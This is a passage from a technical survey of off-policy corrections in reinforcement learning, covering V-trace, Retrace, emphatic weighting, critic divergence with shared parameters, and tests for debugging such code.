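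With lower caps, the bound is too loose to be informative. At ρ̄ = 1 it allows a loss of 32,000 in a problem where no policy can lose more than 10. The actor still does well in this case. Q-trace's values are badly wrong, but they are always exactly 1 higher for R than for L, so each round multiplies the odds of R by e^β and the policy converges to always taking R.

The table compares what the three papers prove. All the results are for learners that store a separate value for each state or state-action pair.

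| Method | Target policy | Behaviour policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-trace | fixed | fixed | the value of π_ρ̄ |
| Retrace, expected updates | increasingly greedy | any sequence | Q* |
| Retrace, from samples | increasingly greedy | must meet the technical condition | Q* |
| Q-trace with an actor | changes every round | fixed | a near-optimal policy if ρ̄ ≥ 1/μ_min |

The last guarantee applies to the best of the policies found in T rounds, or to one picked at random from them, but not to the final policy. It also requires a new stretch of μ's trajectory in every round. Reusing the same samples for each new policy would save a great deal of data, but the paper's numerical experiments suggest that the algorithm can diverge if this is done. None of these theorems covers a learner like IMPALA, whose actor follows a gradient while its data come from a changing mixture of earlier policies,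 so the evidence for that combination is experimental.

### IMPALA's lag tests

IMPALA's experiments on five DeepMind Lab tasks also test how well each correction works when the data lag behind the policy. The learner sampled uniformly from a replay buffer of 10,000 trajectories, so replayed data were much older than data fresh from the actors. The table shows average final returns without replay, then with it. The "Actor only" variant leaves the critic uncorrected, and Espeholt and colleagues call this variant one-step importance sampling.

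| Task | V-trace | Actor only | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 → 47.1 | 51.8 → 54.7 | 40.3 → 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 → 35.8 | 35.9 → 34.4 | 29.1 → 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 → 34.5 | 25.4 → 26.4 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
| Finding goals in a maze | 229.2 → 250.8 | 215.8 → 204.8 | 94.9 → 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 → 46.9 | 43.7 → 41.6 | 16.1 → 11.2 |

Replay lets the learner use each piece of experience more than once, but it increases lag. Adding replay raised V-trace's scores on all five tasks and lowered the uncorrected learner's scores on all of them. It raised the actor-only variant's scores on two tasks and lowered them on three. On the maze task (explore_goal_locations_small) with replay, V-trace scored 250.8, almost three times the uncorrected learner's 85.0.

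One-step correction nevertheless won outright in three of the ten comparisons, on the water maze with and without replay, and on the keys-and-doors task without it. Espeholt and colleagues don't explain the water maze result. Perhaps uncorrected returns carry a distant reward back further than V-trace's shortened traces do, and this matters more in that task than accuracy does. Each figure is the mean of the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the collapse without any correction is far too large to be noise.

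A separate experiment controlled how many updates the actors lagged behind the learner. As the lag grew, V-trace held up better than both plain on-policy learning and the simpler remedy of adding a tiny constant.

### Estimating advantages for a policy that stands still

IMPALA keeps recomputing its targets, whereas Honari and colleagues estimate advantages once per round of updates, for π_T, the policy at the start of the round. They distinguish two kinds of lag. Backward lag is the difference between μ and π_T, which exists before the round begins. Forward lag is the further difference that builds up as the learner makes many updates on the same batch.

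Their argument for the fixed target rests on a lower bound. If J is the expected return, then

J(π) − J(π_T) ≥ E_μ[(π/μ) A_{π_T} − 2γε D/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

Here A_{π_T} is the advantage under π_T, D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities of μ and π in a state, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of π's average advantage over π_T. If π equals π_T, every term is zero, so the bound starts at zero and the learner can try to raise it. PPO normally uses the advantages of the policy that gathered the data, which make the corresponding bound negative before the learner has changed anything. In the running example, it starts at about −130. This is far too pessimistic, but it illustrates why Honari and colleagues want the advantages of π_T.

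The method estimates these advantages with V-trace, and both caps are 1 in the experiments. The estimates are therefore for π_ρ̄ rather than π_T. In the running example they are −0.5 for L and 0.5 for R. Their average under π_T is 0.3, but the bound requires 0. Truncation brings back some of the backward lag that the method is meant to remove. The fixed target does provide stability within a round. If π goes from taking R 80 percent of the time to 90 percent while μ stays at 20 percent, IMPALA's fixed point moves from 5 to 6.67, but the fixed target stays at 5.

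To deal with forward lag, the learner estimates the average of D over a minibatch. If the average exceeds a threshold, a filter drops every sample whose gradient would push π further from μ. PPO instead clips each sample according to its own ratio. In the running example, D is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.1 used in the robot experiments. Raising the probability of R and lowering that of L would both push π further from μ, so the filter would drop every sample and the policy would not change until newer data arrived.

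Honari and colleagues tested the full method, VACO, on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Real asynchronous systems are hard to reproduce, so they simulated lag by keeping a buffer of past policies and assigning a random one to each actor. A larger buffer meant more lag. Over ten runs of 100 million steps, every method did worse as lag increased, but VACO's performance fell less than that of PPO (with or without a penalty on policy change), SPO (a PPO variant) and IMPALA. A cap of ρ̄ = 1 again did better overall than higher caps, as in IMPALA's own sweep.

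The target policy can stay fixed for a round, but the value estimates used for bootstrapping should be current. As the data became more asynchronous, VACO did better when it computed the V-trace targets with the most recent value function, and in some cases it did poorly otherwise.

Few language-model trainers have a critic that this applies to. COPC, the method of Hu and colleagues, has one, and the critic's fixed point shifts when the trained model changes and when a newer copy of the model starts generating the text. Honari and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics, but they used GRPO, which has no critic, and set the alignment ratio to 1. That experiment therefore supports the filter but provides no evidence about V-trace targets for language models.

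### Rewards that have gone out of date

Now suppose that π and μ are the same policy and both take R 80 percent of the time. R's reward changes from 1 to −1, and half of the stored rewards for R predate the change. Every importance ratio is 1, so V-trace treats the data as on-policy. The average stored reward for R is 0, and the critic converges to 0, although the true value is now −8.

Retrace does no better. It gives both actions a value of 0, when the correct values are −7.2 for L and −8.2 for R, so the learner has no reason to switch to L. If a share f of the stored rewards is old, V settles at 8(2f − 1). If the buffer discards its oldest data first, the learner keeps preferring R until new experience fills half the buffer, which takes 500,000 steps in a buffer that holds a million.

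Correct importance weights can even make the estimate worse. Suppose half the data comes from an older policy that took R 20 percent of the time and received the old reward, and half comes from π with the new reward. With full ratios, the old rewards have as much influence as if π had earned them, and a one-step critic converges to 0. Truncating the ratios at ρ̄ = 1 gives the old R samples less weight, and the critic converges to −4.29. Truncation helps here only because the old rewards come from a policy unlike π.

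Prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often, has a similar weakness. At the correct value of −8, the TD error is 1.8 for an R with the old reward and −0.2 for an R with the new one. Sampling in proportion to the size of the error would pick each outdated transition nine times as often as each current one. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out more generally that past experience goes out of date when the environment changes and can mislead the selection of samples. Its method, DEER, bases priorities partly on how much the environment has changed. It improved the performance of off-policy algorithms by 11.54 percent over the best earlier replay methods on four simulated control tasks with changing conditions.

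### Relabelling stored rewards

If only the reward has changed, the state, action and next state in a stored transition are still correct, and the learner only has to replace the reward r. It can compute the new r whenever the reward is a function it can evaluate, such as a reward model trained on human preferences.

Preference-based learners face this problem constantly because they update the reward model during training. Earlier work by Christiano and colleagues handled this with on-policy algorithms, which discard old data and its old rewards but need a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (2021) instead uses an off-policy learner and relabels all of the agent's past experience after every update of the reward model. This stabilised learning and greatly improved performance. According to *B-Pref* (2021), PPO, which learns from recent experience, copes better with a changing reward than soft actor-critic,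 whose reuse of experience makes it both efficient and fragile.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces relabelling to work by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. The technique is still used in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), where a language model supplies the preferences and a DQN agent relabels its whole buffer whenever the reward model changes, so that every stored reward comes from the same version of that model.

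*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts with low-quality data and gives every transition in it a reward of zero. In an ablation on a simulated walking task, performance was worse when these labels stayed at zero throughout training instead of being updated to match the reward model. The fixed-point calculation predicts this result, though the ablation covered only one task and one kind of feedback.

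Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but does not update the critic. In the example, V starts at 8 and has to reach −8. With on-policy data, getting within 0.1 takes 49 expected updates with one-step targets and 17 with three-step targets. Until then, the learner bootstraps from values that still reflect the old reward. Stored targets and advantages are also out of date, so the learner must recompute them from the new rewards. An asynchronous system should store the reward model's version with each reward, or compute rewards in the learner, because an actor may still be using an old model.

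Relabelling stored data with the new reward doesn't add missing experience. The data was collected by a policy that followed the old reward and may have avoided states that matter now. Relabelling also doesn't help if the environment's transitions have changed, because the stored next states are then wrong too. The learner has to discard such data or sample it less often.

Old rewards can still be correct after the task changes. In *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Geishauser, van Niekerk and colleagues (2022) train a dialogue system on one subject after another, such as hotels and then trains, aiming to keep it good at all of them. They use CLEAR, which combines an on-policy step on recent dialogues with an off-policy step on stored ones. The off-policy step also keeps the policy and critic close to their past outputs. This approach makes sense when the state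 shows which task the agent is facing. If the state in the running example included a flag for the old or new reward, there would be two states, with correct values of 8 and −8, and both halves of the buffer would be useful. Without the flag, the critic can only average the two values, and holding it close to its past outputs would preserve the error.

### When other agents change

Other agents' policies affect what happens after an action, so a change in those policies can also make old data misleading. The remedy depends on whether the learner knows the other agents' action probabilities.

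Zawalski, Osiński and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend V-trace to cooperating agents that train together. Their algorithm, MA-Trace, treats the agents' choices as one joint action, whose ratio is the product of the individual ratios. They prove that the fixed point is again the value of the intermediate policy, now with joint probabilities, and they correct an inaccuracy in IMPALA's proof.

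In the joint version, the agents' actions can be correlated under the intermediate policy π_ρ̄ even though they are independent under both μ and π. Suppose two agents each choose between L and R, and the team earns 1 when they match. Each takes R with probability 0.2 under μ and 0.8 under π. Both joint policies match 68 percent of the time and are worth 6.8. With ρ̄ = 1, the smaller of μ's and π's probabilities is 0.04 for each matching pair and 0.16 for each mismatched pair. After normalizing, π_ρ̄ matches only 20 percent of the time, so V-trace converges to 2. The effect is milder with a small lag. If each agent's probability of R goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the true value is 5.05 and V-trace gives 4.5.

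Zawalski and colleagues tested MA-Trace on 14 StarCraft battle tasks. With 30 actor programs, training was unstable and ended with worse results when they left out the importance weights. With the weights, adding actors sped up training without lowering performance. They tested only cooperative tasks and suggest that competitive ones may need further changes to the algorithm.

Suppose R pays 1 when an opponent leaves an opening and −1 when it blocks, and the opponent used to leave an opening 90 percent of the time but now does so only 10 percent of the time. The learner still chooses R 80 percent of the time, so its ratios are all 1 and don't correct for the change. The old data therefore give a value of 6.4, but the true value is now −6.4. Relabelling can't fix this, because each stored reward is still correct for what the opponent did on that occasion, and the error is in how often openings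 and blocks appear in the data.

If the learner knows the opponent's old and new probabilities, as it can when it trains against copies of itself, it can include them in the ratio. An opening then gets a weight of 1/9 and a block a weight of 9, which gives the correct value of −6.4. Truncating the joint ratio at 1 reduces the weight of a block to 1, so the critic converges to 0, the value against an opponent that blocks half the time. If the opponent's probabilities are unknown, the learner cannot compute the ratio and must rely on recent games.

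## What changes when the critic is a neural network

All the convergence theorems so far, including those of Daley and colleagues for traces that depend on the past, assume a table with a separate entry for each state or state-action pair. Updating one entry doesn't change the others, so how often a state appears in the data affects only how fast its entry converges. Off-policy learning then only has to correct the targets, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so each update also changes the estimates for other states, and frequent states have more influence than rare ones.

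Retrace and V-trace correct for the actions that μ took after reaching a state, but not for how often it reached that state. Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and shared parameters the deadly triad, because it can make value estimates grow without limit.

### A critic with one parameter

An example with two states and no rewards shows the problem. From either state, the action "right" leads to state 2 and "left" leads to state 1. The target policy π always goes right. The behaviour policy μ chooses each action half the time, so it spends half its time in each state. The critic is linear, meaning that it estimates a state's value by adding up features times parameters. It has a single parameter, θ, and the features of states 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, so its estimates are θ and 2θ. Both true values are 0, so the critic is exactly right when θ = 0.

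*Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests V-trace on this problem with a discount of 0.9. Take one-step targets and a cap of 1. A left has a ratio of 0 and changes nothing. A right has a ratio of 2, which the cap reduces to 1. After a right, the TD error is 0.9 × 2θ − θ = 0.8θ in state 1 and 0.9 × 2θ − 2θ = −0.2θ in state 2. The learner multiplies each error by the state's feature, and a right from each state makes up a quarter of the data. For a step size of 1, the average change in θ is

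0.25 × 1 × 0.8θ + 0.25 × 2 × (−0.2θ) = 0.1θ.

The estimate therefore moves away from 0. An update in state 1 raises θ to bring that state's estimate closer to its target, but this raises the estimate for state 2 twice as much. Updates in state 2 lower θ, but μ visits state 2 too rarely for them to offset the increases. Under π the agent would stay in state 2 after its first step, so nearly every update would shrink θ.

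Truncation does not cause the divergence. When π is deterministic, the policy V-trace evaluates is exactly π, and removing the cap doubles the growth from 0.1θ to 0.2θ. In the paper's experiment, all 50 one-step V-trace runs diverged, whatever the step size.

### Retrace and longer traces

Touati, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Convergent Tree Backup and Retrace with Function Approximation*, give the corresponding example for action values. The states and policies are the same, but the critic has one parameter for right and another for left, each with features of 1 and 2 in the two states. Because π is deterministic, Retrace and Tree-backup have identical trace weights. With unending trajectories, the parameter for right changes on average in proportion to itself times

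(6γ − 5 − β) / (1 − β), where β = γλ/2.

If this number is positive, the parameter grows without limit. That happens when γ is above 5/6 and λ is below (12γ − 10)/γ. With γ = 0.9, Retrace diverges for any λ below about 0.89 and converges for larger values. When γ exceeds 10/11, it diverges even with λ = 1. Every trace weight in this example lies between 0 and π/μ, as the tabular proof requires.

V-trace with both caps at 1 follows the same formula. At γ = 0.9, V-trace diverges with targets of one, two or three steps and converges slowly with four or more. Longer targets help because they rely less on the critic's own estimates.

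The outcome also depends on how close μ is to π. The table shows how often μ must go right for V-trace to converge in this problem, with both caps at 1.

| Discount | One-step targets | Unending trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 81% |

An appendix to *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any fixed π, importance-weighted learning with a linear critic is stable if μ visits states in nearly the same proportions as π. The table shows how much closer the proportions must be as the discount approaches 1.

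Recent theory still needs conditions of this kind. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence for chains that look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, but only when the discount is below a limit that depends on the difference between the two policies' chains. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) analyses an off-policy learner with clipped ratios, and has to assume separately that its linear critic is stable on μ's data.

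### What the estimate means if learning converges

If the network can represent the value of the intermediate policy π_ρ̄ exactly, that value is still a fixed point, because the average TD error is then zero in every state. The two-state example shows that the learner may never reach it. A network usually can't represent the value exactly, and then the errors only have to cancel across states. For one-step V-trace with a linear critic, the condition is

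Σ_x d(x) Z(x) φ(x) δ̄(x) = 0,

where d(x) is the share of the data in state x, Z(x) is the average TD-error weight there, φ(x) is the vector of features and δ̄(x) is the average TD error under π_ρ̄. States therefore count for more if the data visit them often and the two policies overlap there.

A small example shows how much this can change the answer. State X always leads to state Y, and the episode ends after Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 1, leaving Y gives 0, and there is no discounting. Actions don't affect the rewards or transitions, so X has value 1 and Y has value 0 under every policy. Suppose the critic represents both states identically, so it has a single estimate, v, for both. The two policies have the same action probabilities in X. In Y, they have the running example's probabilities, so Z is 0.4 with a cap of 1.

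With one-step targets and ρ̄ = 1, X contributes 1 + v − v = 1 to the average error and Y contributes −0.4v. They cancel at v = 2.5, which is more than any policy could earn from either state. The other settings give:

| | ρ̄ = 1 | ρ̄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| c̄ = 0 (one-step) | 2.5 | 1 |
| c̄ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

If both states count equally, the best single estimate is 0.5. A table would give 1 and 0 at every setting. With shared parameters, ρ̄ can therefore change the answer even when it doesn't change the value of π_ρ̄, and c̄ affects more than speed and noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) make the same point about λ, which doesn't affect the solution in a table but does when the critic can't represent the true values.

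Retrace has a similar limitation. Touati and colleagues describe its solution, when it converges, as the function that stays the same after a Retrace update followed by a projection. The projection maps the updated function to the closest one the critic can represent, with errors weighted by how often μ visits each state-action pair.

A neural critic therefore learns at best an approximation of the value of π_ρ̄, fitted mainly to the states in the data. This description comes from linear critics and is less exact for a network, because a network's features change as it learns.

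### Gradient-corrected Retrace

Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves an estimate towards its target and ignores the fact that the same parameter change also moves the target. That is how θ runs away in the two-state problem. Touati and colleagues instead minimize an error that takes both movements into account. If the average Retrace update for a linear critic is Aθ + b, with A a matrix and b a vector, their error is

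½ (Aθ + b)ᵀ M⁻¹ (Aθ + b),

where M is the average of φφᵀ. The error is zero exactly where the average update is zero, so the method keeps Retrace's fixed point.

The gradient of this error is a product of averages, which a learner can't estimate without bias from a single transition. Touati and colleagues avoid this by introducing a second set of parameters, ω. After each transition, the learner updates a running trace e and then both sets of parameters:

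e_t = γ c_t e_{t−1} + φ_t

ω ← ω + η (δ_t e_t − (ω·φ_t) φ_t)

θ ← θ − α (ω·e_t) (γ E_πφ(x_{t+1}, ·) − φ_t).

Here c_t is Retrace's trace weight, δ_t is its usual TD error, and η and α are step sizes. The vector ω estimates the direction ordinary Retrace would move the critic, and the last line changes θ to shrink that movement.

The same fix works for the one-parameter V-trace critic. There A is 0.1 and M is 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 2² = 2.5, so ω settles at 0.1θ/2.5 = 0.04θ. The average change in θ is then −0.1 × 0.04θ = −0.004θ. This change is proportional to A², so θ shrinks whether A is positive or negative. But it shrinks slowly, because the change is 25 times smaller than the one that made the original learner diverge.

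Touati and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to the solution falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, if A and M are invertible, features and rewards are bounded, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In their experiments, Retrace and Tree-backup diverged on the two-state problem and on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem designed to make such methods fail. The gradient versions converged on both. They also tested policy evaluation on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, with importance ratios as large as 30. The error of GQ(λ), a gradient method that uses full ratios, rose sharply as λ increased, but gradient Retrace's error did not.

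The repair doesn't change which states get the most weight, so a critic that converges this way is still fitted to μ's data. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC, a related gradient method, converges with off-policy traces without forcing the parameters back into a bounded region, as earlier proofs required. This proof also assumes a linear critic.

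Elelimy and colleagues brought multi-step gradient methods to neural networks. Earlier versions either used only one-step errors or needed second derivatives. Replacing PPO's critic update with a gradient method gave significantly better results on two simulated robot tasks and comparable results on two others. Another version, which learns from each step as it arrives, beat StreamQ, a recent competitor, on every game in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. These results are promising, but the experiments used ordinary λ-returns, so they give little evidence of how a gradient-corrected V-trace or Retrace would perform in a large agent.

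### Emphatic weighting

Emphatic methods change how much each state counts. They multiply the whole update for a state by an extra weight, the follow-on trace:

F_t = 1 + γ w_{t−1} F_{t−1},

where w is the importance ratio π/μ. Its average in a state measures how often π would reach that state, with later visits discounted, if it started from the states in μ's data. The 1 stands for the visit itself, and the second term for visits that earlier states would have led to.

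In the two-state problem, the average weight is 1 in state 1, because π never goes there, and 19 in state 2. One-step V-trace then changes θ by

0.25 × 1 × 0.8θ + 0.25 × 19 × 2 × (−0.2θ) = −1.7θ

on average, so the expected update converges.

However, the weight has infinite variance. Each right multiplies it by 1.8 and adds 1, and each left resets it to 1. About one left in a thousand is followed by ten rights in a row, which bring the weight to about 800. Capping the ratios at 1 inside F keeps the weight below 10, and the average change in θ is still negative, at −0.064θ. With γ = 0.99, though, θ would grow again, because state 2 would need an average weight above 24.5 and the capped version gives it only about 3.

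*Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adapts the weight to multi-step targets in two ways. In the first, WETD, the learner divides the data into windows of n steps, and every state in a window bootstraps from the state at its end. The first state gets the weight F and the others get 1. In the second, NETD, every state has its own n-step target, and the weight looks back n steps at a time:

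F_t = 1 + γⁿ w_{t−n} … w_{t−1} F_{t−n}.

With on-policy data and γ = 0.99, the weight F settles at 100 for WETD, but at 10.46 for NETD with ten-step targets and 3.84 with thirty-step targets.

Two more versions, WEVtrace and NEVtrace, match V-trace's fixed point by using π_ρ̄/μ instead of π/μ. Computing this ratio involves dividing by Z, which requires μ's probabilities for all the actions in a state, not just the recorded one. Dividing by Z also makes the weights larger than those built from the truncated ratios alone. NEVtrace's derivation is only approximate for targets longer than one step.

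The diagnostic results show this trade-off between correctness and noise. On the two-state problem with one-step targets, NEVtrace converged slowly and its error sometimes jumped late in training, while NETD with capped ratios learned quickly and was stable after some early fluctuations. In a nine-state corridor, where ordinary V-trace was already stable, the emphatic methods had the lowest errors. But every method with V-trace targets diverged on Baird's counterexample, including the emphatic ones, since a stable average update does not guarantee convergence when the weights are this noisy.

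The Atari experiments used Surreal, an agent based on IMPALA. Its main policy chose the actions, and two additional policies, with slightly different discounts, learned from the same data to improve the shared network. Only the additional policies were trained with emphatic weights. The table gives scores, with human performance as 100 percent, over 57 games after 200 million frames, with three runs per game.

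| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Surreal, no emphasis | 403% | 1,565% |
| NETD on the critic | 428% | 1,508% |
| NETD on the critic and actor | 497% | 1,793% |
| NEVtrace | 317% | 1,503% |

WETD diverged despite several attempts to reduce its variance. The best emphatic version improved on the baseline in 100 of 171 comparisons, with a reported p-value of 0.016. The test was one-sided and treated three runs of the same game as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The version designed to match V-trace did worse than using no emphasis. The best version used capped ratios, which lack the same theoretical guarantee.

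*Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) tested emphatic weights in a different setting and found no consistent benefit. The full method ended with a lower cost than the version without them in 19 of 40 matched runs. Emphatic weighting is therefore worth trying when a learner is clearly unstable, but there is little reason to add it by default.

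### Why large agents usually train anyway

Despite these counterexamples, IMPALA, LASER and the Atari agents that used Retrace all trained successfully with neural critics. In 2026, Han and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with Retrace on replayed data, using targets of at most five steps. This combination matched their own method on a simulated humanoid but earned lower returns on the other four tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) found variants of deep Q-learning less unstable than their reputation suggests. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes the usual failure as "soft divergence" rather than growth without limit, so value estimates can be poor even when they remain bounded.

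Small policy lag probably explains much of this. If μ is only a few updates old, it visits nearly the same states as π, and the stability result for similar policies is relevant. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that V-trace's successes came where the data were only mildly off-policy. In tests by Honari and colleagues, IMPALA's performance declined as lag increased, which fits this account, although truncation bias also grows with lag and could also contribute to the decline.

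Fresh data help for the same reason, and a smaller share is enough when targets are long. Suppose the learner in the two-state problem mixes μ's data with data from π, which stays in state 2. With γ = 0.9 and one-step targets, θ shrinks if more than a fifth of the data are fresh. With γ = 0.99, the required share is 85 percent for one-step targets and 23 percent for twenty-step targets. Instability may therefore have contributed to LASER's poor results without fresh data.

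The 2018 study of deep Q-learning found that longer multi-step returns improved performance and produced fewer unrealistically high values. It also found that strongly favouring some replayed transitions over others, which moves the data further from the current policy, caused more instability.

Network size is a less convincing explanation. Larger networks can treat states more separately, as a table does, but in that study they were more unstable, except with double Q-learning, as in Double DQN. Many agents also compute their targets from a frozen copy of the critic, which they update only occasionally. In the two-state problem, this slows divergence but doesn't prevent it. If the learner fits θ completely to one-step V-trace targets before refreshing the copy, each round still multiplies θ by 1.04.

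## Checking the code and the running learner

Mistakes in V-trace or Retrace code usually produce plausible numbers, such as a value estimate of 6.4 where the correct one is 5, and rarely crash the program. Correct code can also look wrong, because V-trace only converges to the target policy's value if ρ̄ is high enough. Tests on small problems with known answers can help distinguish bugs from this expected behavior before training, and fresh runs of the policy can help during training.

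### Three tests with known answers

The first case to test is π = μ with λ = 1 and both caps at least 1, where every V-trace target must equal the n-step return. The value estimates should differ between states, because equal estimates would hide mix-ups between V(x_t) and V(x_{t+1}). With rewards of 1, 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and estimates of 4, 5, 6 and 7 for the four states, the targets are 6.913, 6.57 and 7.3. Changing the estimates of 5 or 6 must not change the first target.

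This test catches errors in rewards, discounts and the end of the sequence. For example, if the backward recursion starts from the last state's value instead of from zero, the program counts that value twice and the first target becomes 12.016.

The on-policy test doesn't check the ratios, because they are all 1. The running example can check them with ρ̄ = 4, its largest ratio. A table must then converge to 8, the value of π. To avoid sampling noise, the test can list all 1,024 sequences of ten actions, weight each target by the sequence's probability under μ, and move the estimate to the weighted average. With c̄ = 1, correct code starting from 0 gets within 0.01 of 8 in about 40 updates.

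In the next test, ρ̄ = 1 and the estimate must reach 5, which takes about 100 updates. A result of 8 in this test means the code is wrong, even though 8 is the value of π.

This last test covers the setting most people use. The IMPALA code in Ray's RLlib library caps both the critic's ratio and the actor's ratio at 1 by default, and the RLax library also caps V-trace's ratio at 1. Anyone who tests such code with its default settings and expects 8 will reject a correct program.

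The table shows the results of some common mistakes. Each result comes from training on the first state's target, using the same ten-step sequences with c̄ = 1. The on-policy test detects none of these mistakes.

| Code | Result with ρ̄ = 4 | Result with ρ̄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 5 |
| Cap on the TD-error weight ignored | 8 | 8 |
| Ratios always 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio upside down (μ/π) | 0.15 | 0.59 |
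| TD-error weight applied twice | 9.85 | 8 |
| Trace weight from the next action | 8.77 | 6.40 |
| Gradient flows through the target | 9.36 | 7.21 |

The check must be run at both ρ̄ = 1 and ρ̄ = 4. A program that ignores the cap still passes at ρ̄ = 4, and one that applies the weight twice happens to reach π's value at ρ̄ = 1.

Retrace must reach 7.2 for L and 8.2 for R in the same example, and changing μ must not change the result. Values of 1.8 and 2.8 mean the code bootstraps from the recorded next action instead of averaging over π.

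### Trace indices and episode ends

In RLax, the argument names show that V-trace and Retrace index their trace weights differently. The V-trace function takes the ratio for time t−1, the step whose value it updates, while the Retrace function takes the action probabilities for time t.

With ρ̄ = 1, using the wrong index in V-trace moves the estimate from 5 to 6.40. This is closer to π's value of 8, so the bug can look like an improvement. In Retrace, the same error changes the individual targets but not the fixed point, so a test of converged values can miss it.

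A useful check is therefore to compare individual targets with those from a slow, simple loop. Zehnder tests every fast routine in *rl-triton* this way, with a tolerance of 0.0001, because errors in these calculations often produce finite, plausible values. The test data should include off-policy actions, a true termination, a time limit and a sequence that stops mid-episode. The library accepts only 32-bit numbers, because the 16-bit format bfloat16 would accumulate noticeable rounding errors over long sequences.

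A simple test of how the code handles episode ends is to make every action in the running example end the episode. The value of π is then 0.8, but with ρ̄ = 4, code that ignores the ending and bootstraps from the next episode's first state gives 8.

A subtler mistake is to remove the next value but let later corrections cross the episode boundary. The estimate still converges to 0.8, because corrections from the next episode average zero when the value estimates are correct. They only add noise, so comparing individual targets is again the way to find the error.

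The opposite mistake is to treat a time limit as a true ending. If the running example has no true ending but the program cuts it off every ten steps, a tenth of the one-step targets leave out the next state's value. The estimate settles at 0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 4.21 instead of 8. Code with a single "done" flag can't avoid both mistakes. PufferLib, a library that *rl-triton* uses for comparison, has only one such flag per step.

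### Gradients through the target

The critic's loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the target. The code must treat the target as a constant, but the target depends on V, so automatic differentiation will compute gradients through it unless the code blocks them.

In the running example, a one-step learner with this bug minimizes the average of ρ²(r − 0.1V)², so each weight is squared. With ρ̄ = 1, the estimate should converge to 5. It instead converges to exactly 8, which looks right, and does so 16 times more slowly than correct code converges to 5. With ρ̄ = 4, the buggy learner's estimate converges to 9.85.

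The targets are correct, so the quickest test is to check the gradient. For an R with V = 4 and a one-step target of 4.6, half the squared error should have a gradient of −0.6 with respect to V. If the gradient also flows through the target, the result is −0.06.

Default settings differ even within one library. RLax blocks the gradient in its V-trace function but not in its general function for off-policy returns, which can compute Retrace targets. PyTorch's *VTrace* module blocks it by default. If the data already contain value estimates, that module uses them instead of calling the critic. When actors store their own estimates, the learner may therefore bootstrap from an old critic without anyone noticing.

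### Wrong behaviour probabilities

The tests so far use the correct μ. In a real system, another program supplies μ's probabilities, and errors in them are harder to detect.

The worst error is to recompute μ's probabilities with the learner's current parameters. Every ratio is then 1, and in the running example the critic learns 2, the value of μ. The logs look normal, with no truncated ratios and an average weight of 1, but the error is detectable because the ratios stay at 1 even when the data are several updates old.

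If the learner uses an intermediate version of the policy instead, the error shows up in the average of the full ratio, which should be 1. Suppose the wrong parameters give both actions a probability of 0.5. The ratios become 0.4 for L and 1.6 for R, and their average over μ's actions is 0.64. With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace converges to 3.85 instead of 5.

Temperature causes a similar problem. Many programs divide the policy's logits by a temperature before sampling, which makes the choices more or less random. Suppose the current policy takes R 80 percent of the time, but the actors sample at temperature 2 and so take R only 67 percent of the time. If the actors record the probabilities for temperature 1, all the ratios are 1 and the critic learns 6.67 instead of 8.

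With few actions, one can compare the recorded probabilities with how often each action occurs. With a large vocabulary, it is easier to compare the average of −log μ over the recorded actions with the entropy of the recorded distributions. The two should agree, but here the average is 0.69 and the entropy is 0.50.

Numerical precision matters most for language models, where one program usually generates the text and another computes the gradients. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the two programs can assign significantly different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), one cause is that one program may round an intermediate result to 16 bits while the other keeps it in 32 bits.

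*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the importance ratio into two factors:

π/μ = (π/p) × (p/μ).

Here p is the probability the training program computes with the weights that generated the text. The factor π/p measures how much the policy has changed since then, and p/μ measures the numerical disagreement. A trainer that uses p in place of μ leaves out the factor p/μ. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the documentation for this feature in the language-model library verl, describes this as a common mistake.

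Training can suffer badly when the generator's probabilities differ from the trainer's. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares a standard text generator with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. In training a 30-billion-parameter model, the reward with the standard generator fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the VeXact run reached 0.753.

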